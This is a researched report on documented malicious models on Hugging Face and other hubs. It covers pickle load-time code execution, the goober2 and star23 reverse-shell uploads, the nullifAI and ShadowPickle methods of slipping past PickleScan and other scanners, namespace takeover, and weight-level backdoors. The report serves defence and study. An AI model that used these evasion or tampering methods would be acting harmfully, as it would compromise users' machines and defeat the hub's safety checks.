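# Malicious and Tampered Models on Public Model Hubs: The Documented Cases

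## How model hubs work and how a file on one can do harm

A model hub is a public website that stores trained AI models and lets software download them by name. Anyone can open an account and upload a model, and people anywhere in the world can be running it a few minutes later. Hugging Face is the largest hub, and most of the publicly documented cases happened there.

People who plan for AI emergencies rehearse a scenario in which a model that many organisations downloaded from a public hub and built into their products turns out to be compromised. They make assumptions about who would do this, how, and how far the damage would spread. Security researchers have been publishing real cases since 2023, so we can examine who uploaded or altered the models, how the harm worked, how many people the files reached, and what damage anyone confirmed. The answers depend a good deal on what a hub stores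 and how a program gets a model from it.

### Repositories, names and revisions

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder that runs on Git, the version-control system programmers use to keep every past version of their code. According to *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, a repository contains configuration files, weights, and any code or information a user might need. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine its behaviour. Software uses the configuration to arrange those numbers into a working model. The repository usually also has a model card, a page that explains what the model is for and often how to run it.

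A model's address has the form Author/ModelName, where Author is the namespace, the account name of the person or organisation that published the model. In Saraf and Balassiano's example, the organisation AIOrg publishes a model at AIOrg/Translator_v1. A developer puts that address into a line or two of Python, and a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers finds the repository, downloads the files and builds the model in memory. Nobody has to look at the web page, and a company server can fetch the same address automatically every night for years.

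The address does not specify which version of the files to download. The developer can choose one with an optional setting, the revision, which can be a branch name, a tag or a commit hash, according to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*. A branch is a line of work whose contents change with every upload to it. A tag is a label for one state of the files, and the owner can move it to another. A commit hash is a long identifier that Git computes from the saved state itself, so it always refers to the same state. If the developer leaves the setting blank, the program usually gets the latest state of the main branch, as it does with NVIDIA's *utils.hf download utils*, a helper for fetching models. In that case, whoever controls the repository at the time of the download decides which files the program gets.

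Pinning a download means giving the commit hash. Bandit, a tool that looks for security mistakes in Python code, has a rule called *B615* that flags downloads without one, because an attacker could replace the files behind an existing branch or tag name. A tag like "v1.0.0" does not satisfy the rule, although it looks like a fixed version. Pinning does not protect a developer whose chosen file was malicious from the start, since the pinned download will keep delivering that file. It should help if a stranger later takes over the name and builds a new repository under it, because the old hash will not exist there and the download should fail.

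### How big the hub is, and how lopsided

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) reported in September 2026 that the hub had more than 3 million models, more than 18 million users and over 200,000 companies. These are the buyer's figures, because Jensen Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia, which had just agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users and over 2 million models.

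Hugging Face was by far the largest of the fifteen model hubs that *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared in July 2024. It had about 752,000 models, while the second largest, Spark NLP, had about 41,000. This is one reason why most of the recorded bad uploads were on Hugging Face. It is hard to tell from outside whether the smaller hubs have fewer bad uploads or have only been searched less.

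Most of those 3 million models have hardly any users. theCUBE Research counted 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, or roughly 2,500 more a day. About 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (some 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The popular models also tend to be small. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on the hub's own summer survey, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of historical downloads among models whose size is known, and models with over 100 billion weights account for only 1%.

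A malicious model uploaded under an unknown name will therefore reach almost nobody by default. To cause anything like the rehearsed emergency, an attacker has to get a new upload into that 1.5% or take control of a name already there. A high download count is a poor guide to how many people ran a model, because it counts requests for files, and one automated system can make thousands of them.

### Four ways to do harm

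The most direct way a model file can do harm is by running code when it loads. The harmful code, called the payload, has whatever access the user's own account has. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found models on Hugging Face whose payloads collected details of the victim's machine, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can give the machine commands. The code can also be outside the weights file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines program files that sit next to the weights in a repository and run during loading. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported that datasets on the hub could also carry loading scripts, which ran by default when a user loaded the dataset.

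A second way is to use the model card to tell the user to download and run a script, supposedly to set up the model. The script is malware. This method doesn't depend on the model's file format, and the repository may contain good weights or none at all. The hub gives the attacker a page that looks trustworthy. A likely payload is an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, session cookies and wallet keys and sends them to the attacker.

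An attacker can also change the numbers in a model's weights so that it gives wrong answers about a chosen subject, or so that it misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, which is called a weight-level backdoor. This harms whoever relies on the output but doesn't put the user's computer at risk. A scanner, a program that checks uploaded files for dangerous code, can't detect the change because there is no code to find. Of the four methods, only this one changes how the model itself behaves, and it has no close counterpart in ordinary software packages, which booby-trapped files, fake instructions and stolen names have long affected.

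Finally, an attacker can replace the file behind a trusted name. Zhao and colleagues mention two ways to do this. The attacker can use a leaked access token (a string that lets a program act for an account) to upload as a respected publisher, or can register a name that a respected publisher has abandoned. An easier, related method is to open an account under a lookalike name that a hurried reader will mistake for the real one. Taking over a name does no harm by itself, but it lets the attacker deliver a loading payload, a malicious script or altered weights to people who trust that name.

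### Why reading a pickle file can run code

Kellas and colleagues write that nearly all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use one file format, pickle. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk, and it is attractive because it can save almost anything.

A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, while a simpler format would store only the object's contents. Python includes a small interpreter that carries out these instructions in order, using a stack (a pile of items in memory) as its workspace. Most of the instructions are routine, such as putting a number on the stack, starting a list, or adding an item to the list. At the end of the file, the interpreter gives the program the item on top of the stack, which is the rebuilt object.

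Some objects also need a particular library function to rebuild them. A block of weights, for instance, may need one to read in the numbers and arrange them. So pickle has an instruction that looks up a function by name among the Python modules on the reader's machine and puts it on the pile. Another instruction takes a function and its inputs off the pile and calls the function. Ordinary model files routinely use both instructions for legitimate purposes.

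Plain pickle places no limit on which function the file may name. If the file names one that runs operating system commands, the interpreter looks it up and calls it like any other. The call finishes while Python is still reading the file, before the program has a model to inspect. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a variant in which the file imports an existing object and modifies it, without calling anything obviously dangerous at that moment. It also explains that malicious files are hard to recognise by function name alone, because the same function can be used for legitimate rebuilding in one file and for an attack in another. Kellas and colleagues date public warnings about untrusted pickle files to 2011, well before model hubs mattered.

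Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model without instructions. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a Safetensors file as a short prefix, a header in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) and then the raw numbers. A program reading the file copies the numbers into memory, and nothing in the file can make it call a function. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits have supported this design.

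Zhao and colleagues compared fifteen model file formats by whether they allow code injection. They rated pickle and four close relatives as open to it, and four formats from the TensorFlow and Keras family as partly open because they allow custom operations. The remaining six, including safetensors and GGUF (common for running language models on personal computers), had no known way to inject code at the time. These six formats protect only against code in the weights file. A safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights, and a repository can include a malicious script alongside a harmless weights file.

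### What PyTorch's restricted loading changed

PyTorch, the main library for building models, saves them with pickle, which is a large part of why the format spread. Since version 1.13, PyTorch has included a restricted loader, the "weights-only" unpickler, which reads the same files but allows only a short list of PyTorch functions and rejects any file that calls anything else. Developers had to turn it on themselves until version 2.6 made it the default, so loading a file with the default settings no longer runs arbitrary code.

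The restriction closes the easiest route but makes loading less convenient. Without it, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains, PyTorch can often restore a complete model in one step from the file alone. With it, the program must first define the model and then load the weights. Some files also depend on functions that the restricted loader does not allow. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) held at least one file the restricted loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

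When a popular model will not load, users complain, and some library maintainers respond by turning off the restricted loader. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-processing library whose loading function disabled the restricted loader. A user who followed the documentation had no reason to notice. The default therefore protects people who call a recent PyTorch directly, but it may not protect those who use PyTorch through another library.

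In that case, the remaining safeguard is the hub's own scanner, which labels pickle files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". These labels are of limited help. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 files with a valid scan result and found that 2,998, about one in three, were labeled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The flair model drew a warning. To establish that it was harmless, Kellas and colleagues went through the file's operations and then read the library's source code, which is a lot to ask of every user for every model.

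### How common pickle files still are

In the newest count, Qin and colleagues examined the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that users created between July 2025 and June 2026 and that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

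An earlier study, by Kellas and colleagues in March 2025, found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories, and 21% of repositories offered nothing else. That study covered popular repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, and the two groups identified pickle files by different methods. The two figures therefore don't show a fall from 45% to 9% in little over a year. More likely, most people who publish a successful model now choose another format, while older pickle files stay online and in use. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in place for old software that expects it. In the 2025 sample, repositories containing pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, although many may have been of the safetensors copy in the same folder.

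### Three grades of evidence

Reports of malicious models tend to describe very different events in the same alarming terms, so it helps to grade each case by what the evidence establishes about the people behind it.

A demonstration is an upload or attack that researchers carry out to show that something is possible and then describe publicly under their own names. Its payload may work, and strangers may have downloaded it, but its purpose is known. An unattributed live payload is an upload with a working harmful payload whose author and purpose nobody has established. A hostile campaign is one or more uploads whose makers intended to harm real users. That intent is usually evident from the file's context, such as a lure aimed at the general public or an infostealer that sends passwords to an active server.

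The grades do not measure how dangerous a file is. A reverse shell gives the same access whether a criminal planted it or a researcher uploaded it as a test, never wrote it up and forgot to delete it, and the bytes can be identical. The unattributed cases are therefore probably a mixture of both, in unknown proportions. A case can change grade if somebody claims the upload or an investigator links it to a known group. A file that a scanner has merely flagged has no grade until someone establishes that it contains a working payload.

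## The reverse-shell models found on Hugging Face in 2024

In February 2024 the software company JFrog reported a working backdoor hidden in goober2, a model that a new user named baller423 had uploaded to Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* printed the payload in full, described a trap the company had set for whoever was behind it, and gave a figure of about 100 malicious models on the hub. News coverage mostly repeated that figure, but the details of goober2 and related models are more informative and suggest a smaller and stranger incident.

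### What goober2 did when it loaded

JFrog runs a scanner that checks every new model on Hugging Face several times a day, concentrating on PyTorch and Keras files because both are popular and have published methods for hiding code in them. After the scanner flagged goober2, the researchers examined its PyTorch file with fickling, a tool that turns pickle files back into readable Python. The file used a pickle feature called `__reduce__` to run a short program during loading.

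The program checked the operating system and, on anything except Windows, such as Linux or macOS, connected to a server whose address was written into the code. It then attached the session's input and output to that connection and started a command shell, so whoever controlled the server could run commands on the victim's machine. The program tried the connection once, in the background, so loading could continue if the server didn't answer.

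On Windows, the code kept trying to connect until the server answered. It then started PowerShell, the Windows command tool, and passed text between PowerShell and the server. The model couldn't finish loading until PowerShell closed, so a Windows user would probably have seen it hang, either because the server was down or because someone had a session open. Linux users might also have noticed something, because the code redirected the input and output of their own Python session. The backdoor was fairly clumsy, although JFrog called it silent.

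Any damage from the payload depended on somebody at the server sending commands. The payload itself didn't search for passwords or wallets, and it installed nothing that would survive a restart, although *AI Supply Chain Security*, an analysis by the security vendor NSFOCUS, describes goober2 as giving attackers persistent access.

JFrog traced the server's address to KREONET, a high-speed network for South Korean universities and research organisations, and took this as possible evidence that researchers were involved. But an address only locates the machine that received the connection, and a student, a professor or an intruder could have been using a university machine. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also links "many other flagged models" to KREONET, but JFrog reported that link only for goober2.

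### The star23 models

Shortly after goober2 disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same payload in a model called star23/baller13, which was still online. Only the server's address and port number were different. The word "baller" appears in both the account name baller423 and the model name baller13, and JFrog suggested that the two accounts might be connected.

The star23 account had been active for at least two months by then. On 14 December 2023, star23 (2023) wrote "no download" on the page of a sister model, baller12, in *Create README.md*. In January, star23 wrote "do not download" on the page of baller13, in another *Create README.md*. On the baller10 page, star23's *README.md* reads "NO DWNLD". These are the complete texts, with no description of the models or reason to avoid them.

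On 15 December 2023, the user v2ray (2023) wrote "its a virus" in *Report*, a thread on the discussion page of star23/baller8. According to JFrog, Hugging Face blocked baller8 after several such reports. Hugging Face's *star23/baller8* page later carried a notice that the model contained malicious code. NSFOCUS found nine star23 repositories still online after JFrog had published. The hub's scanner could flag these files as unsafe, but at the time a flag was only a warning and did not prevent downloads.

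Zhao and colleagues, who searched the hub later in 2024, counted ten models by star23 with similar code and found that the models did connect to outside servers. Their findings and those of the security companies together give a partial list of where the connections went.

| Model | Location of the server | Network |
|---|---|---|
| baller423/goober2 | Daejeon, South Korea | KREONET, a research network |
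| star23/baller10 | Colombo, Sri Lanka | Lanka Education and Research Network |
| star23/baller13 | Falkenstein, Germany | Hetzner, a commercial hosting company |
| star23/death2 | Falkenstein, Germany, according to NSFOCUS | Hetzner |

The last row is in dispute. Sonatype's *AI Model Security*, from another software-security company, links the address used by death2 to a hosting company based in Poland. Both locations could be right if the company was renting servers in a German data centre.

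NSFOCUS also had older records of attacks from the two Hetzner addresses, including botnet activity (attacks by a network of hijacked computers) between 2017 and 2019. These records are weak evidence of who was renting the servers in late 2023. The latest dates from October 2022, more than a year before the known star23 activity, and hosting companies reassign addresses between customers.

There is better evidence that one person or group made both sets. The code is the same, and goober2 and baller10 use the same port number, 4242. NSFOCUS also lists goober2's Korean address among the four it extracted after analysing star23's nine models. If one of those models pointed there, the two accounts shared a server. However, NSFOCUS may have copied the address from JFrog's report, and its text is unclear on this point.

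In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study*, university researchers Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded files inside an isolated container and recorded what each one did. Nine of the files opened a reverse shell, using identical code with different server addresses, and the code printed in the paper closely matches goober2's. The paper doesn't name the repositories. Its nine files may well be the nine that NSFOCUS found, in which case adding the two counts would count the same uploads twice.

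### The trap

To find out what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy machine that records everything an intruder does. The researchers put it on an outside server, separate from any sensitive network, and stocked it with fake secrets and the applications a data scientist would normally have. The honeypot connected to the attacker's server but received no commands, and the connection abruptly ended after a day.

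The connection shows that somebody was running a server at the address in the code, and that it accepted shells from machines that loaded the model. An attacker would have needed such a server to use those shells, but a curious person could also have set one up only to see whether anybody would load the model.

It is harder to explain why the operator sent no commands. A criminal eager for victims would probably have at least listed the files. The operator may have become suspicious, but without sending a command he could have learned little beyond the connecting machine's address. He may also have been asleep, or have lost interest months earlier and left the server running. The connection could have ended because of a deliberate disconnection or a restart.

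This test covered one machine for one day, and the report doesn't identify which model's server the machine contacted. The result is weak evidence that the operator was not breaking into machines at the time. It doesn't show whether the operator had received earlier connections or what they did with them.

### What the figure of about 100 counted

JFrog reported finding around 100 malicious models, counting only those with "real, harmful payloads" after excluding false positives. But later in the same report, it said that most "malicious" payloads were actually attempts to get code to run by researchers or bug-bounty hunters (outsiders whom companies reward for finding security flaws). One of its examples only opens the calculator on a Mac.

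The two statements are consistent only if "harmful" means that the file runs code its user didn't ask for. Under that definition, the false positives were files that triggered an alarm but contained no working payload, and the calculator payload counts as harmful. It is reasonable for a scanner to flag such files, because a file that can open a calculator could equally open a shell, but most readers will take "100 malicious models" to mean something narrower.

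The company told the news site Ars Technica that a much smaller number of the models, 10, were "truly malicious". That is the better figure for how many uploads could have compromised a user's machine. The report doesn't list the 10, but star23 alone had about that many reverse-shell models, so one or two people may account for most of them.

JFrog charted the flagged models by payload. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 50% could hijack objects and about 20% opened a reverse shell. JFrog doesn't define object hijacking in its text, but it probably means replacing part of the running Python program with the attacker's version. The remaining 30% or so presumably includes the milder payloads JFrog mentions, such as contacting a server to report that the code ran, or opening a browser.

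These percentages are hard to reconcile with the 10 models JFrog considered truly malicious, since a fifth of about 100 models is about 20 reverse shells. JFrog doesn't explain the difference, but some of the shells may have pointed at addresses where nothing could answer, such as the uploader's own machine.

About 95% of the models used PyTorch and the other 5% used Keras, as Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) also reported. Keras files can run code through a Lambda layer, a part of the model that holds an arbitrary Python function. JFrog points out that this code doesn't run when someone loads the model through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which reads only the weights from Keras files, but it does run when they load the file directly with Keras. PyTorch's share therefore partly reflects where an attack would succeed, as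 well as how popular PyTorch is.

Security researchers also upload models of the kind they are measuring. JFrog itself uploaded MustEr/m3e_biased, which it uses to illustrate a way around the hub's scanner. Zhao and colleagues use gpt2-elite, from the same MustEr account, to show how they analyze a suspicious file.

### Researcher or attacker

JFrog leaned towards the view that researchers or AI practitioners had made goober2 and the star23 models, based on the KREONET address and the "do not download" warning on baller13's page. The other evidence mostly points the same way. Two of the four known servers were on academic networks, and the names baller8, baller10, baller12 and baller13 look like numbered attempts. More importantly, the uploader made no visible effort to attract users. People were unlikely to search for a model called baller13, and the warning would have discouraged those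 who found it.

An actual campaign on the same hub looked quite different. Sonatype describes a case from January 2023 in which a repository called Absurd/Xernya helped distribute fake versions of popular Windows programs such as Notepad++. The criminals bought Google ads to attract ordinary users, and the installer delivered an infostealer. The hub only stored the malware, and no one had to load a model.

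The main argument against the uploads being research is that the payload worked and connected to a real server. A researcher can prove that code runs by having the file open a calculator or contact a server once. Giving the server's owner control of a stranger's machine is unnecessary for that, and JFrog called it a breach of a basic principle of security research. Sonatype wrote that star23 could be doing research but questioned how ethical it was.

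That argument assumes that researchers always follow the principle, and they don't. Sonatype describes AvanModel, a model by the security researcher Peng Ruikai that opens a shell on the user's machine and waits for somebody to connect. Peng's upload was also live and downloadable, so a working shell on the hub is not enough to show that its author is a criminal. AvanModel does differ from goober2 in two ways. Its maker is known, and a waiting shell is usually harder to exploit because home routers and company firewalls block most incoming connections. A reverse shell avoids this problem by connecting out from the victim's machine.

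Zhao and colleagues report that star23's models carried the label "for research use", but the warnings on baller10, baller12 and baller13 don't mention research. A brief "do not download" could come from a careless researcher, or from somebody who wanted an excuse ready. The same study also suggests that the attackers might have been using proxies (machines that relay a connection) to hide their location, because the servers were spread over several countries. But a student with accounts at two institutions and a cheap rented server would produce the same pattern.

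An attacker could still use an obscure malicious model against a specific target by sending the victim a link. Another route is CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in the Transformers library mentioned by JFrog, through which an innocent-looking model could cause a second, malicious one to load. A program fetching the malicious file would ignore the warning on its page. No one has reported any use of goober2 or the star23 models in these ways.

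The uploader was more likely somebody experimenting, perhaps with access to a university network, than a criminal looking for victims. But none of the companies or academics who examined the files could name the uploader, so the models count as live payloads from an unknown source.

### Whether anybody was harmed

No one has confirmed a victim, and none of the published analyses identifies a compromised machine or organisation. JFrog came closest when it wrote that user reports on baller8 indicated that the users "were victims of this model". The report by v2ray doesn't support this. It consists only of the words "its a virus" and doesn't mention a break-in, missing data or even loading the file. Its author could have learned this from the hub's own warning label. The honeypot received no commands that would show what the attacker did to anyone.

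It's unclear how many people downloaded the models. JFrog gives no download figure for goober2. The pages of baller8, baller10, baller12 and baller13 each showed zero likes, which suggests that few people were interested, although anyone whose computer had been compromised would have been unlikely to like the model.

Similar uploads have continued. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, records two more pickle files with reverse shells from February 2025. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, researchers found another on 30 March 2026 in the repository LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model. It posed as the language model Qwen2 but contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte payload that connected to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four live malware samples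 from the hub. One is a reverse shell that uses an Amazon server, probably the same one.

The Qwen2 imitation was downloaded 108 times in three days. Some of those downloads, perhaps most, may have been by security companies, which download new models to inspect them. Dozens of people could still have given an attacker shell access to their machines.

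## Two models the hub's scanner missed in 2025

On 6 February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two models on Hugging Face with a payload similar to that of star23's models. The hub's scanner could label star23's models unsafe, but the hub had not marked these two. ReversingLabs named the evasion technique nullifAI, and people now use that name for the whole case.

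### The two repositories

One repository was glockr1/ballr7. The other was from the account who-r-u0000, and its model name was all zeros. The PyTorch files in both contained a reverse shell much like goober2's. ReversingLabs lists the same server address for both models, so the same person or group probably made them.

ReversingLabs reported the two models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. In its news report *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, Help Net Security judged from screenshots of the deleted pages that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. That would put the uploads in May 2024 or earlier, at most about three months after JFrog's report on goober2 and possibly before it.

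ReversingLabs gives no download count and names no victim. The impact section of the entry in CNCF's catalogue lists only the removal of the models and the repair of the scanner.

### What a hub scanner checks

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time somebody uploads a change. According to its *Malware Scanning*, each file then gets a badge, and visitors see a warning if the scan finds any file unsafe. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have ended in an error.

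One of the checks is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks. For those the hub relies on PickleScan, which reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and extracts the names of the functions the file would import. The hub shows these names beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

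The hub's scanner checks a model's functions against a list of forbidden functions and a list of allowed ones. If a function is on neither list, the user has to decide whether to trust it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) object in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that most users don't know enough about security to decide. The lists also can't be complete, because Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions, and some that look harmless call a dangerous one internally. A longer forbidden list will still miss some of these, while a strict allowed list raises false alarms about safe models. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that checking a file is the user's responsibility.

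Scanners from other companies run alongside the hub's own. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five in all: PickleScan, ClamAV, scanners from JFrog and the security company Protect AI, and VirusTotal, a service that passes each file to dozens of antivirus programs. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds for signs of malicious use, because code inside a model file is often harmless.

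Five scanners provide less protection than one might expect, because two are general antivirus checks and, as *SafePickle* (2026) reports, most existing pickle scanners use the same shallow method of looking at imports. A file that gets past one pickle scanner therefore has a fair chance of getting past the others.

Even when the scanner is right, it only adds a label to the file. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a little tag beside the file and says that people who download models have little or no protection. Nobody sees the tag when a server downloads the model automatically. Trail of Bits makes fickling, the tool JFrog used to read goober2's file.

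In a case from May 2026, the security researcher Hala Ali examined cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, a repository that the hub had already flagged as unsafe but that anyone could still download (*Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali 2026). When she loaded its files in a controlled setting, they collected details of the machine, opened sensitive files, gathered environment variables (settings that often include access keys) and connected to outside servers.

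### Why these two files got no warning

*Hugging Face*, an article on the German technology site heise online, describes a screenshot of the scan results for one of the nullifAI models. According to the article, Protect AI and ClamAV found no problem, and PickleScan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle.

ReversingLabs attributes the missed detections to how the models were compressed. PyTorch normally compresses a model into a ZIP archive, but whoever made these files used the 7z format instead. If PickleScan couldn't open the archives, it never compared the functions inside with its lists.

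PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the archive either, so anyone who downloaded ballr7 and loaded it in the usual way should have got an error message and no reverse shell. To trigger the payload, they would have had to unpack the archive and then load the pickle inside it. This makes the two files much less dangerous than goober2, whose payload ran on an ordinary load.

ReversingLabs found a second weakness. The pickle inside each archive was broken shortly after the payload. To test the effect, the researchers made a harmless pickle file that writes text to disk, and PickleScan flagged it as expected. When they damaged the file near its end, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the damaged file, but only after writing the text to disk.

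PickleScan missed the payload because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so a payload at the start of the file runs before Python reaches the damaged part.

The damage probably didn't hide ballr7, since PickleScan seems never to have reached the pickle. But the damage was the more serious discovery, because it can stop the scanner without stopping the victim's software, whereas the unusual packing stopped both.

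### Who might have made them

ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept for a new attack method, because they didn't use a lookalike name or imitate a popular model. The name and packing support this view, since a criminal looking for victims would be unlikely to choose a model name made of zeros and a file that PyTorch can't load. PyTorch doesn't produce 7z archives by default, so the choice of 7z was probably deliberate, and somebody may have been testing what would get past the scanner.

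But the payload was a working reverse shell, and Help Net Security repeats JFrog's 2024 objection that researchers' payloads usually avoid doing harm. The uploader also doesn't seem to have told Hugging Face about the gap, because the hub fixed it only after ReversingLabs got in touch. A well-meaning researcher would have had more than eight months to report it. Perhaps the uploader was an amateur who lost interest.

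The name ballr7 resembles those of star23's numbered baller models, and the 7 would fit at the start of that series. One person may have made them all, but someone who had read JFrog's report could equally have copied the name. The approximate upload date doesn't show which happened.

Nobody has established who the uploader was, so these are unattributed live payloads. ReversingLabs' press release says that nullifAI "impacted two ML models", which could suggest that someone tampered with existing models. But the company's analysis describes only two repositories with malicious files, and mentions no earlier, harmless version of either.

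### Repairs, and the gaps found since

After the report, Hugging Face changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickle files. Version 0.0.20 also added support for 7z archives, according to the program's change log as reproduced in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*. The next few versions fixed more weaknesses. Versions 0.0.22 and 0.0.23 each fixed two that outsiders had reported, including crashes on files that did not crash PyTorch.

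Researchers have kept finding ways to bypass the scanners. Liu and colleagues searched systematically for functions that attackers could misuse and scanners did not recognise, and found 133. The best of the four scanners they tried missed 89% of them. They told the vendors before publishing and received a $6,000 bounty from Protect AI's programme. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2 December 2025) disclosed three critical flaws in PickleScan, which JFrog had reported on 29 June and the maintainers had fixed by 2 September. GitLab's security notice *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (18 February 2026) records another way to bypass PickleScan.

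JFrog argues that so many organisations depend on PickleScan that it has become a single point of failure. JFrog sells a competing product, but its argument is sound as far as it goes, because a company that scans its downloads with PickleScan is mostly repeating a check the hub has already made. JFrog also advises companies to discard any model whose scan fails for any reason. That rule would have caught the damaged test file, on which PickleScan reported an error. The rule is easy to apply because PickleScan returns different codes for a clean result and a failed scan, according to *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, its page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

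In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues reported testing three new techniques, together called ShadowPickle, against ten scanners and four hubs. One technique had an average evasion rate of 63% across five open-source tools. PickleScan and ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source tool, caught none of the 1,000 models altered with this technique. Fickling caught all of them but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader rejected only 39 of the 1,000 altered models.

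The most worrying result is that a sample model passed all five of Hugging Face's scanners. The hub's version of PickleScan, which is stricter than the open-source one, did mark the samples for the other two techniques "suspicious". The claim about four hubs is weaker than it sounds, because GitHub and the Chinese hub ModelScope had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG had one but did not scan the upload.

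The 63% technique works only if the victim first installs an extra software package that the attacker has prepared. Pradhan and colleagues argue that model pages often ask users to install packages, although they found a file listing such packages in only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a package can usually run code through the package itself, without a malicious model.

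The same tests included 85 malicious models from the collection that Zhao and colleagues gathered on the hub in 2024. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84. Pradhan and colleagues explain that these models mostly use a well-known Python function that nearly every scanner forbids. This is fairly good evidence that scanners now recognise the kind of payload uploaders had been using, but weaker evidence about skilful attackers, because the collection contains only models that an automated search had found.

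### Whether attackers have used such techniques

None of the studies describing these techniques links any of them to a hostile campaign. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded demonstration files to Hugging Face to test its scanners, and named one of the repositories "dont_download_this". This shows that known researchers write warnings like the one star23 left on the baller models, which slightly strengthens the case that star23 was also experimenting.

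Pradhan and colleagues also write that earlier attacks through model hubs have compromised users' machines or stolen their data, citing the ReversingLabs post among their sources. The post describes what the payload could do but reports no case in which it did so.

The closest case to a live evasion since nullifAI is a model from March 2026 that imitated Qwen2. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, every scanner on the hub had either returned "No issue" or not yet run when the researchers found the model, so people who downloaded it probably saw no warning. Its maker is unknown, and the account name, LQCTestingSpace, suggests a test. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, which appears to describe the same upload, says that Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the report and that Amazon took action against the server behind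 it.

The clearest hostile campaign on the hub took place in May 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers delivered malware through a Python script called loader.py and relied on users to run it, so the attack did not depend on getting a pickle file past a scanner.

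## What scans of whole hubs have counted

The cases so far came to light one at a time, when a scanner flagged a file or a researcher searched for them. They don't show how many similar files went unnoticed. Since 2024, several teams have tried to find out by scanning thousands of models at once, in one case nearly all of Hugging Face. Depending on the team, between 1 in 930 and 1 in 7,800 models ran code that a model has no reason to run. Much of that code was harmless in itself, and real malware was much rarer.

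### The search of Ant Group's copy

Zhao and colleagues ran their detection system, MalHug, for more than three months in 2024 on a mirror of Hugging Face that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, keeps on its own servers. They listed every model and dataset on the hub as of 12 July and dropped those that required permission to download. That left 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, about 179 terabytes of files.

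MalHug analyzes files without running them. It disassembles pickle files to extract any code they would run, and it recovers the code inside the Lambda layers of Keras models. It then traces how data moves through that code, because a program that reads the user's settings and sends them to a website is probably malicious, though either action alone may be innocent. MalHug also searches for known text patterns, such as a shell command written out in full. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

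The scan found 91 malicious models uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The scan also found nine datasets with malicious loading scripts, or 1 in 19,600 datasets. Only 6,578 datasets had a loading script, so about 1 in 730 scripts was malicious.

The payloads included remote control, theft of information and simple tests. One of the dataset scripts, in the repository Besthpz/best, closed the Chrome browser, decrypted its saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to an outside server, which has no obvious research purpose. Another, in Yash2998db/stan_small, sent out the user's account name, operating system details and a list of running programs, which could be either a test or the first step of an attack. Zhao and colleagues name no victims of either.

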